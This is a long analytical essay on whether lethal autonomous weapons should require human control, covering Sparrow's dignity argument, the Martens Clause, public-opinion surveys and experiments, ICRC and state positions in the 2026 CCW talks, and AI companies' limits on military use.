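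Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that a missile kills in the same way whether a robot, a remotely piloted drone or a helicopter crew fires it. Sparrow responds that the officer's weapon is the robot she launches, not the missile it fires, so she has to answer for what sending a robot means.

His evidence for the convention is an opinion survey that found strong hostility to the weapons. But people might be hostile because they expect the weapons to malfunction. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) tries to isolate opposition on principle, for example by asking whether people agree that the weapons violate fundamental ethical norms. Someone could agree with that, though, without thinking about respect for the enemy.

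It's also unclear whether people object to the robot or to its autonomy. In *Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems and Respect in Warfare* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2016), Sparrow mentions the public's discomfort when police killed a man with an explosive charge carried by a bomb-disposal robot, which he grants was not autonomous. If killing by robot is itself degrading, human control doesn't remove the insult, and the argument supports a ban on all armed robots. The argument supports human control in particular only if people think a human decision removes the insult.

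### The comparison with corpses

Sparrow compares killing by robot with the mutilation of corpses, which is a war crime although a dead soldier can't suffer. He concludes that mutilation is wrong because it expresses disrespect. What counts as mutilation varies between societies, but the duty to respect the dead is much less open to revision. Herodotus tells of Greeks who burned their dead fathers and Callatians who ate theirs. Both groups were trying to honour their dead, but each was horrified by the other's practice.

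A soldier who mutilated the body of a man with no family, in a place where nobody would ever find it, would do something wrong. So although mutilation usually hurts the dead man's family and may provoke his comrades to take revenge, these harms can't fully explain why it is wrong. Sparrow is right that an act can be wrong because of what it expresses, and that convention can help determine what it expresses.

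The comparison is less helpful for judging how much weight this kind of wrong should carry, because an army gives up almost nothing by leaving corpses alone. Respecting the dead can sometimes endanger the living. In 2014 Liberia's government ordered the cremation of people who had died of Ebola in the capital, against local burial customs, to stop the disease from spreading. The order distressed many families, but it would be odd to call it contemptuous. If a state can justifiably override a convention about respect to save lives in an epidemic, perhaps it can also do so to save civilians in war.

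Some conventions also deserve no deference. In the Book of Judges, a woman drops a millstone on Abimelech's head, and he orders his armour-bearer to kill him so that nobody can say a woman did. Evidently his society thought such a death disgraceful, but no army should keep women out of combat to spare its enemies that disgrace. The aversion to killing by machine is easier to respect because it doesn't depend on contempt for anyone. But a defender still has to explain why the aversion is reasonable, and the obvious answers are the arguments about dignity and individual consideration.

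### The Martens Clause

Sparrow suggests that the Martens Clause, which appears in several treaties on the laws of war, might provide the legal basis for a ban. Under this clause, established custom, the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience" still protect civilians and combatants in cases that no treaty covers.

Fyodor Martens was a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Ticehurst (1997) explains in *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict* that the delegates could not agree about civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. The large military powers thought that an occupier could execute them, while smaller states wanted them to count as lawful combatants. The clause comes from a declaration that Martens read out to get past the dispute.

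Lawyers still disagree about the legal force of the Martens Clause. On the narrowest reading, it reminds states that customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow and accept as binding, continues to apply alongside treaties. A wider reading is that states may not assume they can do whatever no treaty forbids. On the widest reading, the principles of humanity and public conscience are themselves sources of law, so a weapon could be illegal simply because it conflicts with them.

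The International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons did not settle whether the Martens Clause can make a weapon illegal by itself. Britain argued that it couldn't unless a customary rule also prohibited the weapon. Russia called the clause redundant because later treaties had completed the code of war. The court said only that the clause had been an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. Judge Shahabuddeen, who dissented, thought the clause must add something to existing rules, and he looked for evidence of the public conscience in sources such as UN General Assembly resolutions. The lawyer Christopher Greenwood considers public conscience too vague to be the basis of a separate rule.

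The ICRC left the Martens Clause out of its 2005 study of customary law because the content was not developed in enough detail. In Articles of War's *Study 2.0 Featuring the Martens Clause*, the legal researcher Paulina Rob argues that a new edition shouldn't list it among the rules either. She regards it as a tool for finding and interpreting law, which makes it a poor fit for a list of rules about what armies may do. Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the Call* acknowledges that experts disagree, but argues that states must ban fully autonomous weapons in advance to comply with the clause.

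Even on the widest reading, someone has to establish what the public conscience is. In a 2017 post on the ICRC's blog, Sparrow doubts that polls can do this, because people's answers change with the wording of the question, few people know much about the weapons, and nobody has a reliable way to survey the whole world. He proposes that the public conscience consists of the conclusions of an open and inclusive debate in which people have to give one another reasons.

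That standard is stricter than the one Sparrow's argument about vermin requires. A gesture can be insulting because people see it as an insult, even if they can't justify seeing it that way. In the debate Sparrow describes, people who found the machines degrading would have to defend this view to civilians who might be safer if the machines were used. He doesn't try to show in the post that his side would win.

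The principles of humanity could even favour the more accurate machine. Ticehurst quotes the lawyer Jean Pictet, who took them to mean that capturing an enemy is better than wounding him, wounding him is better than killing him, and armies should spare noncombatants as far as possible. The machine is better than soldiers at sparing noncombatants.

### Revulsion in earlier bans

Moral revulsion has helped bring about weapons treaties. The ICRC appealed in 1918 for a ban on chemical weapons, which it called "barbaric", and in 1995 it welcomed the ban on blinding lasers as a "victory of civilization over barbarity". States banned the lasers before armies had used them widely, so a ban can come before a weapon has harmed many people.

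But people condemned these weapons for what they do to the body. Gas chokes and burns, and the lasers would have left soldiers permanently blind, whereas an autonomous weapon could kill with an ordinary bullet. Factors other than revulsion also contributed to the bans. According to the ICRC, military officers' concern about the risk to their own soldiers was critical in the debate on lasers, and evidence from people who treated the victims helped secure the bans on landmines and cluster munitions.

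Revulsion at a weapon can also fade. Many people once thought submarine warfare profoundly unethical, but submarines were useful and became ordinary weapons. Sparrow concedes that people could get used to autonomous weapons in the same way, and that the objection based on revulsion would then lapse. But he thinks it more likely that people who live with robots will become more insistent that robots must not kill.

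The insult is real now, even if attitudes might later change. Similarly, stealing a banknote is theft even though banknotes have value only because people accept them.

### The meaning for civilians

A law that requires human control also expresses an attitude toward civilians. If a more accurate machine is available, the law leaves the job to soldiers, who wrongly kill more civilians. Jenkins and Purves replied to Sparrow that an army can respect people by using the weapon that kills fewer civilians, and their reply applies equally to legislators. For the law to pass Anderson and Pildes's test, a state that respected those civilians would have to accept an insult to enemy soldiers as a sufficient reason to let more civilians die, which is hard to believe.

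In the 2016 interview, Sparrow resists this kind of reasoning with an example. Firebombing an enemy kindergarten might frighten the enemy into surrendering and save more lives than it took, but it would still be wrong. The example shows that saving lives doesn't justify everything. However, the children have a right not to be killed, whereas the soldiers in the test case are lawful targets whom human troops would otherwise attack, so using the machine deprives them only of a human decision about their deaths.

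In a note to *Robots as “Evil Means”?*, Sparrow takes a more moderate position. He says that only the most hardline opponents would refuse to use an evil weapon no matter how many lives were at stake, and he suggests that using one is a moral tragedy even if it saves lives. On this view, a state might be right to choose the more accurate machine and still have reason to regret it.

### A rule that a click can satisfy

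If a treaty required a person to approve every strike but didn't require that the person have time or information, an army could comply by having reviewers approve targets as fast as they appear. The rule might not save anyone, even though it would appear to express concern for human life.

An expressive theory gives a separate reason to reject a rule that requires an operator to click but gives her no chance to notice a mistake or change her mind. Anderson and Pildes hold that an attitude becomes fully real only when someone expresses it. A father who never treats his daughter's interests as a reason to help her doesn't love her. Likewise, a state that requires only the click doesn't respect the people it kills. The click may even make matters worse, because it lets the public believe that somebody considered each death.

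The ICRC wants a sufficiently direct and close connection between what the user intends and what the weapon does in a specific attack, which takes more than having a person press a button. It may require limits on where and how long the weapon operates, and a way to switch it off. A time limit looks less like respect than a person pressing a button does, but it can do more to limit the deaths to those a person actually decided on.

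A rule requiring human approval might be useful even if the approval means little at first. Once states have agreed that a person must approve each strike, critics can demand that the person have enough time and information to make the approval meaningful. This is an instrumental reason for adopting the rule.

### Preserving the attitude

The expressive argument is both intrinsic and instrumental. It is intrinsic because, if sending machines to kill people insults them, that counts against it even if a ban would save no lives. But Sparrow also wants people to "solidify" their present understanding of such killing, so that refusing to send robots becomes part of being a good soldier, much as refusing to commit rape is. A legal requirement could help with that, which is the instrumental part of the argument. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, an essay from the robot arms control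 group that Asaro helped to found, describes repugnance as the possible "engine" of a campaign for a ban. Sparrow hopes that a ban would in turn sustain that repugnance.

The feeling that the machines are degrading needs to be worth preserving, though. If they were wrong only because people find them degrading, states could let that feeling fade. Nobody would then see an insult in them, and fewer civilians would die. A law that kept the feeling alive would be preserving its own justification, and more civilians would die as a result. The norm against rape doesn't have this problem, because rape would be a terrible wrong whatever people took it to express.

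So anyone who wants to preserve the attitude has to say what else it protects. It might remind soldiers and voters how serious killing is, which could make soldiers more willing to show mercy and voters more reluctant to support a war. That would be a large benefit, but this is a prediction about behavior, and nobody can test it properly until some armies have operated under a requirement of human control and others have operated without one.

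## What surveys and experiments show about public objections

People may oppose autonomous weapons because they expect the machines to kill the wrong people or because they object to a machine making the decision to kill. A poll that only counts opponents can't distinguish these reasons, so the most useful studies vary what the weapon does or how often it makes mistakes.

### Lethality and autonomy in nine countries

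The newest large study, *Beyond Killer Robots*, uses a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents used a seven-point scale to rate how appropriate six military uses of AI were.

| Role of the AI | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a decision | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies possible targets for future air strikes |
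| Works with a human in the loop | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests ways to attack during combat |
| Acts autonomously | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

In every country, people gave the lethal uses lower ratings on average than the non-lethal ones. Ratings of the lethal uses fell as the machine took over more of the work, while ratings of the three non-lethal uses were fairly close together. The autonomous lethal system was rated lowest everywhere, but its average rating fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89.

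These ratings suggest that people care about human control over killing, but don't show why. The question gave no error rate, so people who expected mistakes and people who objected to a machine deciding could both give a low rating. The examples also differ in other ways. Finding supply routes counts as non-lethal, although an army might then bomb them. The autonomous lethal system is defensive, and according to the paper, an offensive weapon would probably meet more opposition on principle.

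The survey measured such opposition separately by asking people whether they agreed, for example, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Their agreement barely predicted how they rated the six uses overall. It did predict lower ratings of the autonomous lethal system, in an analysis the researchers had not planned. But believing that AI benefits society predicted higher ratings of that system, about four times as strongly. The questions about benefits covered topics such as economic growth and crisis management, so this result doesn't show that supporters expected the weapon to make fewer mistakes.

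### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, varied the risk of error directly. In June 2022 they asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-mandated operation against insurgents in Nigeria. The commander could strike a suspected training camp in a village using either a drone whose pilot chose the target or one whose computer program chose it. Everyone read that the strike might hit civilians by mistake, and some groups also read how often each drone had misidentified civilians in earlier operations. Respondents then had to say which drone they preferred.

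| Stated risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents | Preferred the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| No figures | 7% |
| Same for both drones | About 13% |
| Slightly lower for the autonomous drone | About 61% |
| Much lower for the autonomous drone | About 66% |

The first percentage comes from the paper, and the others follow from its odds ratios. For example, 7% corresponds to odds of 7 to 93, or about 0.075. Equal risk doubled those odds to about 0.15, which corresponds to 13%.

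When the pilot and the machine posed equal risks to civilians, about 87% of respondents preferred the pilot, which seems to reflect an objection to the machine deciding. But most chose the machine once human control meant even slightly more mistakes. For about half of the respondents, then, the preference for a human was strong enough to break a tie but too weak to outweigh a small difference in risk, which is consistent with a weak pro tanto reason for human control.

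About a third still preferred the pilot when the machine was much less likely to hit civilians. Making the machine's advantage larger changed few answers, and the difference between the last two groups could easily be due to chance. Both people who thought a machine must never decide and people who didn't believe the figures would answer this way.

Participants may well not have believed the stated risks. In a separate survey, the researchers gave 300 Americans the version without figures and asked them to estimate the risks. On average, respondents put the risk of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Someone who started with those beliefs and only half accepted the researchers' figures would still think the autonomous drone more dangerous when the stated risks were equal.

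In the same survey, people who themselves thought the risks were roughly equal still tended to prefer the pilot. This evidence doesn't depend on respondents believing the researchers, and it shows that expected mistakes can't explain the whole preference. But their other reasons may not be intrinsic. In a third survey, of 1,037 Americans, some respondents answered questions about the drones before choosing between them. Those who thought the autonomous drone was more likely to complete its mission were more likely to prefer it.

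A 2026 survey experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, *Mind over Metal*, tested whether this pattern is limited to Americans by comparing people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries. Support for autonomous weapons was highest in China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

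Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2022), in *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments*, asked participants about strikes that had killed civilians and varied how autonomous the weapon was. They measured approval, how ethical the strikes seemed and whom people blamed. This design is better suited to studying reactions to a failure than to testing whether people would accept an autonomous weapon that failed less often than a human.

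### Dignity and responsibility

Of the 1,037 Americans, 41% thought it less ethical for a drone's computer program to kill someone than for a drone's pilot to do so, while 71% saw no difference in dignity. People who thought killing by the program was less ethical were more likely to prefer the pilot, but people who thought it was less dignified were not.

This is some evidence against Sparrow's claim that most people already see killing by robot as degrading. A defender could reply that people may sense the wrong without calling it a violation of dignity. People may also think both drones violate dignity equally, but then having a pilot choose the target would not remove the violation.

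A month after the main experiment, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 836 of the same people three questions meant to measure concern about dignity. People with higher scores were more likely to have preferred the pilot. However, one question was whether "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans", which is almost an objection to autonomous weapons, so some connection was to be expected. The connection was not statistically significant in the groups where the machine was less likely to make a mistake.

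A fifth group in the main experiment read that the risks were equal and that officers would be held responsible for unlawful deaths. This assurance about responsibility didn't significantly increase support for the machine. Most people in the third survey thought that autonomous drones made it harder to hold someone responsible, but this belief didn't predict which drone they preferred.

### Reasons from a list and reasons in people's own words

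Moral objections look more common in ordinary polls than in these experiments. In December 2018, Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* found that 61% of 18,795 people were opposed and 22% were in favour. A second Ipsos poll, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned in December 2020, covered 28 countries. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports that 62% were opposed, 21% in favour and 17% unsure.

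In the 2018 poll, 66% of opponents were concerned that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill", and 54% that they would be unaccountable (Amnesty International, 2019). In the 2020 poll, 66% of opponents again chose the moral objection, while 42% worried about technical failures. The percentages in each poll add up to more than 100, so some opponents must have had more than one objection.

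Mistakes feature more prominently when people explain their objections in their own words than when they choose from a list. Most participants in *Algorithmic Aversion?* who preferred the pilot and had seen no risk figures wrote about errors or the difficulty of recognising civilians. Some objected on principle, including one who wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands". None used the word "dignity". A list of reasons may suggest a thought that people wouldn't otherwise have had, or help them express one they couldn't put into words.

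Moral objections aren't always intrinsic. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, used two large American surveys to separate whether people hold a view as a moral conviction from what the view is about. Someone might have a firm moral conviction that armies must protect civilians, and support a more accurate machine for that reason. Horowitz and Maxey found that moral conviction was common, but some attitudes depended on results, especially the protection of civilians.

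### Effectiveness and the safety of one's own troops

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans and found that 55% opposed autonomous weapons, including the nearly 40% of all respondents who were strongly opposed, according to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*. In a 2016 experiment, Michael Horowitz tested how firm such opposition was by telling some respondents that the weapons were more effective than the alternatives, or that they would protect American troops. *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) reports baseline results similar to Carpenter's, although the sample was not representative. It also reports that support rose when the weapons seemed more useful.

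Carpenter (2016), in *How not to measure the public conscience*, objected that Horowitz's test was one-sided because it left out the scenarios that people in her own survey feared, such as civilian deaths, robots running out of control and more frequent wars. Horowitz answered that some of his respondents had read that autonomous weapons were no more effective than other weapons. He said he had left out scenarios in which they were worse because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them, and he wanted to find out what might change their minds.

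That is a reasonable way to test whether opinion can change, but it doesn't show why people objected in the first place. Someone who thinks it wrong for machines to kill might still accept their use to save American soldiers, just as someone who thinks lying is wrong might lie to save a friend. Effectiveness also differs from accuracy, since a weapon can destroy more targets without sparing more civilians. Carpenter wrote in Good Authority that supporters in her survey usually appealed to national self-interest, such as protecting "our troops", and seldom to humanitarian concerns.

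### Machines and moral decisions outside war

Psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in 2018 that people also dislike machines making moral decisions in other settings, even when the outcomes are good. This suggests that better results alone might not remove the objection.

But the aversion depends on the decision. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* compares two cases in which a runaway trolley will kill several people. In one, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person instead. In the other, someone can stop it by pushing a person off a footbridge into its path. In the diversion case, people objected to an AI deciding, whichever choice it made. In the footbridge case, they objected to sacrificing the one person, whether a human or an AI decided.

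*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes other exceptions. People accept a human nurse giving a patient medicine by force but object to a robot nurse doing so. However, they accept either nurse disobeying an order that would violate the patient's autonomy. If the same holds for weapons, people might welcome a machine that could veto a strike but still object to one that could order a strike.

Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, found that people can be averse to a type of weapon even when casualties are the same. They asked 1,046 Americans about strikes that varied randomly in weapon, civilian casualties and chance of success. Casualties had the largest effect, but people sometimes preferred a conventional strike to a less deadly one with a weapon they disliked, such as a chemical weapon. The experiment did not include autonomous weapons, so it shows only that such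 an aversion is possible.

### Soldiers and people in war zones

In *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons*, Carpenter (2013) reported that opposition was higher among military personnel, veterans and their families than among the general public, and highest among active-duty troops. But only about 1 in 200 American adults is on active duty, so a representative sample of 1,000 would include about five such troops, too few to support a firm conclusion about them.

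Later studies of soldiers mostly concern trust. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) tests what affects American officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions. *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems* (Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka 2025) uses a survey of Australian cadets to study topics such as how people and machines work in teams. A soldier could trust a machine to hit the right target and still think it shouldn't decide to kill anyone.

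Evidence from people living through wars is even scarcer. *Beyond Killer Robots* did not include Ukraine or any other active conflict zone. In the 2018 Ipsos poll, 41% of Israelis supported the weapons and 41% opposed them, while Indians supported them by 50% to 37%. *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko, 2025) describes an experiment in the United States and wartime Israel that varies whether an operator or a machine decides on drone strikes. The article gives Lushenko's expectations but no results.

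Even in that experiment, the participants' own armed forces use advanced drones. The Americans who chose a drone for the strike in Nigeria would not have been in the village. Villagers might care more about accuracy because their lives depended on it, or they might distrust figures supplied by the army bombing them.

### From opinions to moral claims

Horowitz warns that many people have no settled view of autonomous weapons before someone asks, so their answers can change with the information they receive. Popular culture may also influence their answers. In 2018, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter ran an experiment on whether science fiction affects political attitudes to "killer robots", and the answer in their article's title is "Yes and No". Even if films shape some people's fears of these weapons, those fears aren't necessarily mistaken.

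Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, who tried to explain why many people find killing by robots repugnant, doubt that such data can support a moral claim. The doubt applies to both sides. If 87% prefer a human pilot when the risks are equal, that doesn't show that using the machine would be wrong, especially if some of them still expect it to make more mistakes. Nor does a 61% majority for a machine that is slightly less likely to hit civilians show that the other 39% are wrong to refuse it.

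## The reasons given by governments, the Red Cross, churches and AI companies

Organisations that want a treaty on autonomous weapons have to defend it in public, so their reasons are easier to classify as intrinsic or instrumental than poll answers are. Many give both kinds. In the UN talks, however, governments justify human control almost entirely by the need to comply with the laws of war. The ICRC made ethics one of its main arguments in 2018 but now also relies mostly on law.

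### The Red Cross

In its 2018 ethics report, the ICRC asked whether machines that complied with the law could acceptably make life-and-death decisions. It recognised that precise machines might comply with the law better and cause less harm. But it gave weight to the argument that it matters how a person is killed, including how the decision is made, and not only whether they are killed. The ICRC thought that the loss of human agency, responsibility and dignity might rule out autonomous weapons aimed at people, and might even restrict those aimed at objects if destroying the objects would endanger people.

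In May 2021 the ICRC asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, both on ethical grounds and to protect civilians and soldiers who are hors de combat. It also asked for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, mainly because their effects would be indiscriminate.

The ICRC still wants both bans, but in the legal paper it updated in March 2026, it derives them from the laws of war. It leaves ethics and the Martens Clause out of that paper, though it notes that states must also address the ethical concerns.

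The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) gives three main reasons for banning weapons that target people. (The CCW is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the UN talks take place.) The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. Police might also use them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort. And armed groups, criminals or terrorists might acquire or modify them.

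A machine that reliably recognised surrender would remove much of the first concern. The other two would remain, because more accurate targeting doesn't stop a government from using a weapon against protesters or a criminal gang from buying one.

The table sets the legal reasons for the ICRC's proposed limits beside the ethical reasons in its 2018 report.

| Limit | Legal reason | Ethical reason |
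|---|---|---|
| No weapons with unpredictable effects | They may strike indiscriminately | The user's intention may have little connection with the result |
| No weapons that target people | A person's legal status can change within seconds | Loss of human agency, responsibility and dignity |
| Other weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks | A bus that carried troops may be civilian again by the time of the strike | Limits on targets help to connect the user's intention with the result |
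| Limits on time and area, and a way to switch the weapon off | The user must judge in advance whether possible strikes are lawful | The same connection, and the ability to intervene |

Some legal reasons for human control don't depend on how accurate machines are. According to the ICRC, the laws of war require people to judge whether the attacks they plan or carry out are lawful, and they can't delegate this to a machine, even one that judges better. This leaves open why the law should contain such a rule. The justification is instrumental if the rule exists because people judge better. If it exists because a person ought to decide, the law rests on an ethical reason that the ICRC's legal paper leaves out.

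The ICRC also says commanders must ensure beforehand that every possible strike will comply with the law. A commander could hardly give that assurance even for a machine that is more accurate than the soldiers she would otherwise send.

### Human Rights Watch and the Holy See

Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, combines the two kinds of reason more openly. In its 2026 statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Bonnie Docherty asked states to keep a provision under which a human can assess both legal obligations and ethical considerations. She also wanted references to human rights law and a ban on weapons that target people, but was willing to leave both for later negotiations. In a longer 2025 report, *A Hazard to Human Rights*, the organisation makes the intrinsic argument that machines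 cannot understand the value of a life and that they reduce people to data points.

Some of Human Rights Watch's demands have both instrumental and intrinsic justifications. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (January 2026), the organization asks states to restore a requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to its users. A commander who can't foresee what a weapon will do can't prevent its mistakes, and she can't be said to have decided who dies.

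The Holy See gives the clearest intrinsic reason. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and that human dignity itself depends on proper human control over the choices AI programs make. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican document on AI, objects that autonomous weapons lack the human capacity for moral judgement. Neither statement makes an exception for machines that make fewer mistakes than soldiers.

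Francis's successor, Leo XIV, devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), he has joined advocacy groups in urging quick action, before AI weapons become too common to regulate easily. This is a practical reason to hurry that even someone who cared only about civilian deaths could accept.

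### Ethics in the UN text

From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts worked on the elements of a possible agreement. The CCW has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft as of 18 December 2025, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law. The draft repeats the Martens Clause but does not use the word "dignity". It mentions ethics once, in a measure that asks for "due regard for ethical considerations" within the chain of command. It therefore presents ethics as something for the people in command to consider when they use a weapon, rather than as a reason for having people in command.

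The choice of justification may have affected what the draft covers. The draft does not ban weapons that target people, which the ICRC thought raised the most acute ethical concerns. By the summer, it also no longer included a provision that limited autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. Since the ICRC defends both rules on legal grounds too, an appeal to ethics might not have changed either outcome.

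### What states mean by control

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, last revised in 2023, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It does not require anyone to approve each strike. Its stated aim is instrumental: to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks.

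The United States made a similar argument at the expert group's final meeting. According to an automatic transcript of the 1 September session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), it described control and human judgement as parts of complying with existing law and said they "should not be legal rules or standards" themselves. It added that armies have built automated controls into weapons for decades, and that these controls carry out what people have already judged the law to require.

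Turkey agreed that human control is valuable as a policy but denied that customary law yet requires it. Czechia thought the decisive question was whether an army could use a given weapon lawfully.

Yet Czechia also said that people may not hand the legal assessment to another autonomous system. If compliance were all that mattered, a machine that assessed legality better than a military lawyer should be an acceptable substitute. Like the ICRC, Czechia assumed that the law requires a person's judgement, not just a correct answer.

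Other states wanted more than a finding that an attack would be lawful. New Zealand said that such a finding is necessary but doesn't show that anyone controls the weapon. Ireland proposed that people must keep both the judgement needed to determine that the weapon's effects will be lawful and the ability to act on it throughout the operation. It argued that a decision made once, before activation, means less as time passes. Germany liked most of this wording but feared that "throughout the operation" would imply constant oversight, which it said the law does not require.

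Ireland's argument closely resembles Lieblich's argument that officials must keep exercising discretion because circumstances change. Ireland's could rest on respect for the people under attack, but Ireland presented it as a matter of legal compliance. Egypt openly gave a reason a delegation might do this when it explained that its own wording was designed as a bridge between states that regarded human judgement and control as the mandatory core of the text and states that saw them only as a means of complying with the law.

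The disagreement also affected a practical limit, the number of attacks a weapon may carry out by itself. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had suggested dropping the reference to it. Czechia supported him, because a weapon that defends against many incoming threats may have to fire many times in a short time. Ireland wanted to keep the reference as one of the few concrete limits on how long a single human decision could remain valid. Both concerns were reasonable, and the group could have met them with a limit that exempted missile defence.

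India and Italy supported keeping the reference to ethical considerations, although India did not regard the listed measures as necessary in themselves. A state can more easily accept a duty to consider ethics than a ban, because it decides for itself what ethics requires.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch described the report's central requirement as "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. The December draft had put human judgement first and had referred to international law in general. The United States had supported both changes, but Portugal had warned that the new word order might be read as allowing control without a human.

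States also attached their own interpretations. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, Turkey understood the references to control and human judgement as setting no standard beyond existing law. Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, but it still considered the result a solid basis for negotiations.

### The November 2026 review conference

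The report went to a review conference of the CCW's members in Geneva in November. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them members of the CCW. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference start negotiations.

On 21 November, after talks through the night, the conference's members agreed to spend two more years on a possible accord. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the chair, Julien Thöni, described this as an agreement to start drafting an international instrument. ABC News reports that the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. Activists blamed Russia and the United States in particular for blocking stronger language.

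Russia had argued at the preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully applies to these weapons, that nobody has given a convincing reason for preventive bans or restrictions, and that the weapons have big advantages that could reduce harm. It called human control important for complying with the law but wanted each state to choose the form it takes. The United States also holds that existing law is enough. Turkey objected to using the expert group's work as a basis for a binding treaty. China was less specific, supporting the continued development of rules within the CCW and wanting any new mandate to rest on consensus.

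These arguments show a weakness in justifying human control only by the need to comply with the laws of war. Every state already has that obligation, so an opponent can reply that a new treaty would add nothing. Russia's claim about the weapons' advantages is close to Arkin's, and if it were true, compliance would be a reason to use the weapons.

Supporters of a treaty can answer without appealing to dignity. Ireland said that the CCW exists because general principles need spelling out when new weapons appear. Austria warned that without clear common rules, each state would develop its own interpretation and weaken the law. Austria's worry is realistic, because Turkey and Ireland already disagree about whether control has to continue after launch.

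### Anthropic's refusal

AI companies have also had to explain why they would limit military use of their models. In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to permit its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

In a public statement that February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current AI systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would put American troops and civilians at risk. He also doubted that, without proper oversight, the weapons could exercise the judgement that professional soldiers do. But he accepted that they might prove critical to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable.

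Anthropic's stated objection was to unreliability, so this part of the statement would not rule out the more accurate machine if it existed and had proper safeguards. Anthropic's position is therefore much closer to Heyns's first question, "Can they do it?", than to the Pope's view that no machine should choose to kill.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also warned that a handful of people could operate an army of drones without needing anyone else to cooperate. More accurate weapons would not remove this concern. It is instrumental, and is the same as Zając's concern about obedient machines under authoritarian rule.

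OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon shortly after Anthropic's refusal. The contract language it published barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. This limit is based only on compliance with standards the government sets, and the government can change its own policy.

### Whether to campaign on accuracy or dignity

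Campaigners have often argued that autonomous weapons can't tell civilians from combatants. Rosert and Sauer, two German political scientists, think relying on this argument is risky, because it no longer applies once engineers build a weapon that can.

In their 2021 article *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer compare the campaign against autonomous weapons with earlier successful campaigns against anti-personnel landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. Landmines and cluster munitions were already killing and maiming civilians, and campaigners could show the injuries. Autonomous weapons are harder to present this way because autonomy is a function that an army can add to many kinds of weapon, and much of the harm lies in the future. Rosert and Sauer would put dignity first because they conclude that campaigners copied a strategy that does not suit autonomous weapons.

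States agree more readily about legal compliance than about dignity. The ICRC noticed in 2018 that many states were more comfortable discussing whether armies could use new weapons lawfully. In the expert group, governments as far apart as Austria and Russia accepted a report that ties control to the law, but they seem unlikely to agree on what human dignity requires of an army. Lawyers can also apply a rule about distinction to a particular weapon, whereas even philosophers who take dignity seriously disagree about which weapons violate it.

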